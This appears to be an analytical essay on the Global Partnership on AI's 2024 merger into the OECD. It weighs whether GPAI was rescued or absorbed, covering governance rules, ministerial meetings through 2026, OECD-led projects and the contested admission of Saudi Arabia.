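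Governments seem to have changed their minds as well. In the merger plan that GPAI's Executive Council approved in June 2024, they asked the combined group of experts to provide "AI-specific policy, research and technical advice". This was the role GPAI's experts had argued for, although the merger also ended their separate organisation.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

So far, the main assessments of GPAI come from its own experts, a centre that depended on its projects, and a former official of the OECD, which took it over. A full evaluation by someone with no role in either organisation is harder to find. Asking a few dozen officials which GPAI reports they had used, and what they would have done without them, would be more useful for such an evaluation than reading all the reports.

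The drafting record from the autumn of 2023 could show who first proposed the words that became Article 50(2), the EU rule on detection, and whether that person had GPAI's report or had met its authors. An email or a briefing note would be stronger evidence of GPAI's influence than any number of similarities in the text. The business portal could be judged by how many firms used it, how many went on to hire a supplier, and whether any of the four governments kept it running after the tests ended.

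Governments could supply the rest by publishing lists of the projects they have adopted. Ministers didn't ask for such lists in New Delhi. Each entry would need to name the ministry responsible and the programme or law that changed. Wyckoff's "dearth of useful outputs" would be hard to defend if most of the 29 members listed even two or three projects. If most had none to list, the experts' count of 18 projects in a year would matter very little.

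## Why GPAI merged into the OECD's AI work, and whether it was rescued or absorbed

GPAI was about to lose its secretariat when its ministers promised, in December 2023, to strengthen its independent identity. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end that month. Members had tried and failed to negotiate a new agreement during 2023, so they settled for a six-month extension to 30 June 2024 and set out to find a permanent arrangement before then.

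GPAI's secretariat gave this history in its June 2024 concept note for the merger, but did not explain there why the talks failed. Money and control probably both played a part, since Wyckoff describes complaints about each.

### Two options and a deadline

A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. Neither option renewed the old arrangement. The council chose the joint body the same day.

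GPAI had little choice but to merge, because leaving the OECD would have meant finding a host, staff and money in under four months, and the concept note names no candidate host. Members did set priorities for the joint body, which were to keep GPAI's identity and brand, involve more countries, and make it easier for experts and the support centres to contribute.

The secretariat drafted the plan at the members' request. Its staff already worked at the OECD, so the people who would run the merged body also wrote the first version of its rules. Governments then revised that draft almost until the deadline. In June the Executive Council asked for clarification about the support centres, and one member, not named in the note, wanted more on equal status and budget oversight. The council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment in writing, with silence counting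 as consent.

Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. India had also hosted the meeting seven months earlier at which members promised GPAI independence. Its Press Information Bureau (2024) presented the consensus on GPAI's future as a sign of India's leadership in AI.

### What the members agreed to

The merger brought 44 countries into one body: the OECD's 38 members and the six GPAI countries outside it. The EU also takes part. Sixteen of the 44 had never joined GPAI and came in automatically because they belonged to the OECD. Thirteen of those were European, and the others were Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. The merger made GPAI more European and reduced the share of countries from outside the OECD from six in 28 to six in 44.

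The promise of "equal footing" was meant to protect those six by giving every member government the same say over GPAI's work, rules and membership, whatever its status in the OECD. The Plenary, where member governments meet at least twice a year, approves the work programme, new members and publications. It decides everything by consensus, so on paper Senegal can block a proposal as easily as the United States can. In the old GPAI, a two-thirds majority could usually outvote an objector.

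Members are less equal in funding the partnership and controlling its budget. The secretariat relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute. Members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, compared with the €54,000 that the old secretariat asked of members. At that rate, the original six non-OECD members would pay €120,000 in total, which would cover very little of a secretariat's costs. The partnership approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the OECD budget that only OECD countries adopt. India can therefore block a GPAI project but cannot vote on the OECD budget that funds the staff.

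The plan also combined GPAI's Experts Group with the OECD's own network of AI experts. The resulting community has more than 500 people, according to the partnership's page *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others. The plan does not mention self-nomination, which the old GPAI had allowed. The chairs of the experts' working groups attend the Plenary as observers, alongside the three support centres, business, trade unions and civil society. They can speak but have no part in decisions. They can also sit on the Steering Group, which prepares proposals for the Plenary but makes no decisions. Experts on the old Steering Committee could block a proposal that governments wanted.

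The biggest change was in how reports are written and approved. Under the old rules, a project's own experts had the final say. Now the secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. It then writes the full document, again consulting the experts. The Plenary must approve the document before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos, so a single government can keep a report from carrying the GPAI name.

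Experts can still run other projects under an "affiliated" brand, with its own logo. Members get three weeks to comment on each proposal. The partnership's budget pays for none of these projects, so they depend on Canada, France and Japan, which fund the centres, and on any partners the centres can find.

### Two ways to read the merger

The merger can be seen as a rescue because GPAI faced the deadline without a settled host or reliable income, and the merger gave its secretariat both. It also ended some waste, since many governments had been sending officials to both GPAI and the OECD's own working party on AI, and paying for two overlapping secretariats. The OECD (2024) argued that the merger would build "important bridges between AI policy development and research". That was a reasonable hope, because GPAI's experts had long wanted to advise on policy, which became part of their job,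 and a ministry is more likely to use a report that its own government has approved.

But the secretariat got the secure funding. The experts' new projects for 2024 had been short of money, and the merger created no fund for such projects. An expert with a good idea now has to get it into the official work programme or find a sponsor, much as before.

The experts also lost control of their conclusions. Under today's rules, their 2023 proposal on detection tools for generative AI would have needed approval from every member to carry the GPAI name, including the United States, where many of the companies it targeted are based. Members might have approved a weaker version, but probably not in time to affect the EU's negotiations.

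The merger rescued GPAI's secretariat and name but absorbed its experts. The independence promised in December 2023 had a practical effect, because every GPAI publication had to state that GPAI was separate from the OECD, and the merger ended that separation. GPAI could not pay for its own office, so defenders of the merger are right that independence was not worth much to the secretariat. But governments could have accepted the OECD's money and staff and still let experts publish under the GPAI name without a veto.

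### Ministers since the merger

The merged body's ministers held their first meeting in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. In their declaration, they confirmed that GPAI would keep its name, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They praised it as "unique, diverse and inclusive" and wrote of "convergence" with the OECD's work, but they no longer called it independent, less than a year after the pledge in New Delhi.

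The need for consensus also limited what members could endorse in Belgrade. In July, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD's principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Five months later, with a larger membership, someone suggested mentioning the UNESCO text again. The chair, Serbia's science minister Jelena Begović, kept it out because members did not all agree, according to the official record (GPAI, 2025), which does not name those who objected.

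Ministers promised to meet again in Bratislava in 2025. Slovakia announced a GPAI summit for 25 and 26 November, with a ministerial council and a "Bratislava Declaration", in a note circulated that May (Council of the European Union, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2025). The event held that week was mostly about education. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists a high-level summit on AI, a meeting of ministers on AI in education and an OECD forum on skills, but no GPAI council. Slovakia's education ministry organised the forum with the OECD, according to STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025). The high-level summit may have been what remained of the original plan.

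Ministers did meet once in 2025, when France hosted a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris in February, around the time of its AI Action Summit. Justin Trudeau joined the closing ceremony, according to his office. More than 50 ministers attended, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. Ivan represented Romania, which is not a GPAI member, so the meeting was broader than a GPAI Council meeting.

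The next council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, on the margins of India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. Singapore is outside the OECD, as are India and Serbia, which had also held the chair since the merger. This is decent evidence that equal footing means something in practice. However, the meeting ended with a co-chairs' summary instead of the annual council statement or declaration that the merger plan had envisaged. Neither kind of text is binding, but governments have to settle their differences to agree on a declaration, while a chairs' summary can list everyone's priorities without choosing between them.

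In that summary, GPAI's co-chairs reported that ministers had "underlined the success" of the merger. The officials' meetings support this claim better than the ministers' meetings do. The Plenary held its fifth meeting in June 2026, so the regular work continued even when ministerial meetings fell behind schedule.

### What the OECD would have done anyway

Most of the projects that ministers singled out in February 2026 were OECD products, including the database of AI policies, the catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process. A long list of work under the GPAI name is therefore weak evidence that the merger succeeded, and whether the merger changed the work matters more.

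The merger probably changed little for the Hiroshima framework. Companies and other organisations use the framework to report publicly on how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct, including how they identify risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD built it at the G7's request and launched it in February 2025. A second version followed in late May 2026, at an event tied to a meeting of G7 digital ministers. It added tick-box answers, so that readers can count how many organisations report a given practice, and took account of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) counts 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025.

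That is good progress for a voluntary scheme, though the organisations are describing their own conduct. GPAI's ministers supported wider participation, which may have helped. But the G7 requested the framework and the OECD did the work, so it would almost certainly exist even if GPAI had closed in June 2024.

The AI Policy Toolkit is a more mixed case. It is an online guide that helps governments choose priorities and find examples of other countries' policies. In the session covered by Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*, Costa Rica's representative Marlon Avalos explained that his country started the project because many developing countries lacked the means to turn the OECD's principles into policy. Costa Rica belonged to the OECD and had never joined the old GPAI, so it could have made the same proposal without a merger.

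The OECD released the toolkit under the GPAI name, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. GPAI contributed a little more than its name. The design document, *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, describes written comments from OECD and GPAI delegates in late 2025, and workshops in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. At the Bangkok workshop in March 2026, staff of the Tokyo support centre gave a talk on GPAI, and the centre's parent institute presented its research on multilingual AI (GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the Second Co-creation Workshop* (2026)). Japan and the United Kingdom supported the workshop.

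The toolkit also has a better test of success than most GPAI projects have had. *The OECD AI Policy Toolkit*, a blog post on its launch, proposes judging it by the policies it helps to shape and says it should be possible to name concrete cases within a year, which has not yet passed. If such cases appear, they will be better evidence of success than the number of workshops, though the OECD will still need to show that governments would not have adopted the same policies without the toolkit.

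### Where the merger made a difference

The clearest product of the merger is a study of AI agents in the workplace. By June 2025 the Tokyo centre and the OECD secretariat were preparing to run it together (GPAI Tokyo Centre, *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2025). At a workshop that November, experts asked for the study to cover more regions and subjects. The centre interviewed companies and other organisations in several countries, and its head, Yuko Harayama, presented the results to governments in June 2026 (GPAI Tokyo Centre, *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2026).

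The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published in September, appears to be the result. It is based on interviews about how organisations develop, use and govern agents. This is close to what the merger's supporters had promised. A nationally funded centre collected evidence from practitioners, the secretariat helped turn it into a publication, and governments discussed the findings along the way.

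The project also supports the view that GPAI was absorbed. The OECD published the paper in its own series and listed itself as the author, with GPAI among the keywords. The work took about fifteen months from preparations to publication, which is slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI agents. The old GPAI had responded faster to generative AI, though with a meeting rather than a finished study.

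The centres' other work is more modest. In November 2025 the OECD secretariat presented a plan for 2026 with two kinds of project (GPAI Tokyo Centre, *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2025). The study of agents was a "GPAI project", while the centres' work on multilingual AI and their student groups were "GPAI-associated projects", which fall outside the official programme. Students in the Tokyo group investigated how people were using AI. This is worthwhile, but quite different from the tools for governments that the centres used to emphasise.

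The centres also run innovation workshops, where experts develop ideas for new projects. More than 170 people attended the one in Tokyo in May 2025, according to *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025). A year later the centres held the workshop outside their own cities for the first time, in Rio de Janeiro. Participants worked on AI literacy, cooperation on governance, AI for scientific discovery and training AI on local cultures. Task forces were to turn the ideas into proposals for the 2027 work programme, which the Plenary was due to discuss in December 2026 (GPAI Tokyo Centre, *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop*, 2026).

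The Rio proposals will test how well experts' ideas can reach policy. If the Plenary takes several of them into the official programme, the experts will have a dependable way to get their ideas staffed and funded, which they lacked before. If it leaves all the proposals as associated projects, the centres will have to pay for them.

### The new members

Ministers had talked of attracting developing countries, but the first two countries to join after the merger were Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income. The €20,000 fee is small even for a poor government, so it is unlikely to keep poorer countries out. Applicants also have to show that they can nominate qualified AI experts, which is harder for a country with few of them, and every existing member has to approve them.

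They can now join other bodies as well. In July 2026 Oman became one of 29 founding members of a separate organisation, the Global AI Cooperation Organisation, according to Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026). The toolkit's workshops have let GPAI reach non-member countries, but attending one does not give a government any say over the work programme.

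Malta's membership was easy to justify. It is an EU democracy, and according to Malta Invest (2026), its government wanted a stronger international position in digital governance. Saudi Arabia's membership was much harder to justify. Applicants must show a proactive role, at home and abroad, in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy whose courts have jailed people for posts on social media. Only fourteen months before welcoming it, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed individual liberty and democracy as shared values.

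The Saudi government bases its case for membership on its activity in AI policy. In Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026), the head of the country's AI authority points to more than 60 policies submitted to the OECD's observatory, the third-highest total in the world, and to plans to extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East. The number of policies a government submits is a very poor measure of whether it respects rights. Members could also argue that a partnership limited to democracies would have little influence over how other governments use AI. That is a serious argument for working with Saudi Arabia, but GPAI can invite non-members to its meetings as observers.

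Admission requires consensus, so every member either supported Saudi Arabia's entry or did not object to it. The co-chairs' summary welcomes the country but does not explain how it met the human-rights condition. Members may have read the condition as applying only to a government's AI policies, or may have put diplomatic and commercial interests first. Either way, admitting Saudi Arabia weakened GPAI's claim to be a coalition built on democratic values, which had been one of the United States' main reasons for joining in 2020.

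Countries are supposed to keep meeting the conditions after they join. The old GPAI's rules allowed expulsion, but the concept note for the merged body does not mention it, and a partnership that works by consensus probably could not remove a member that objected.
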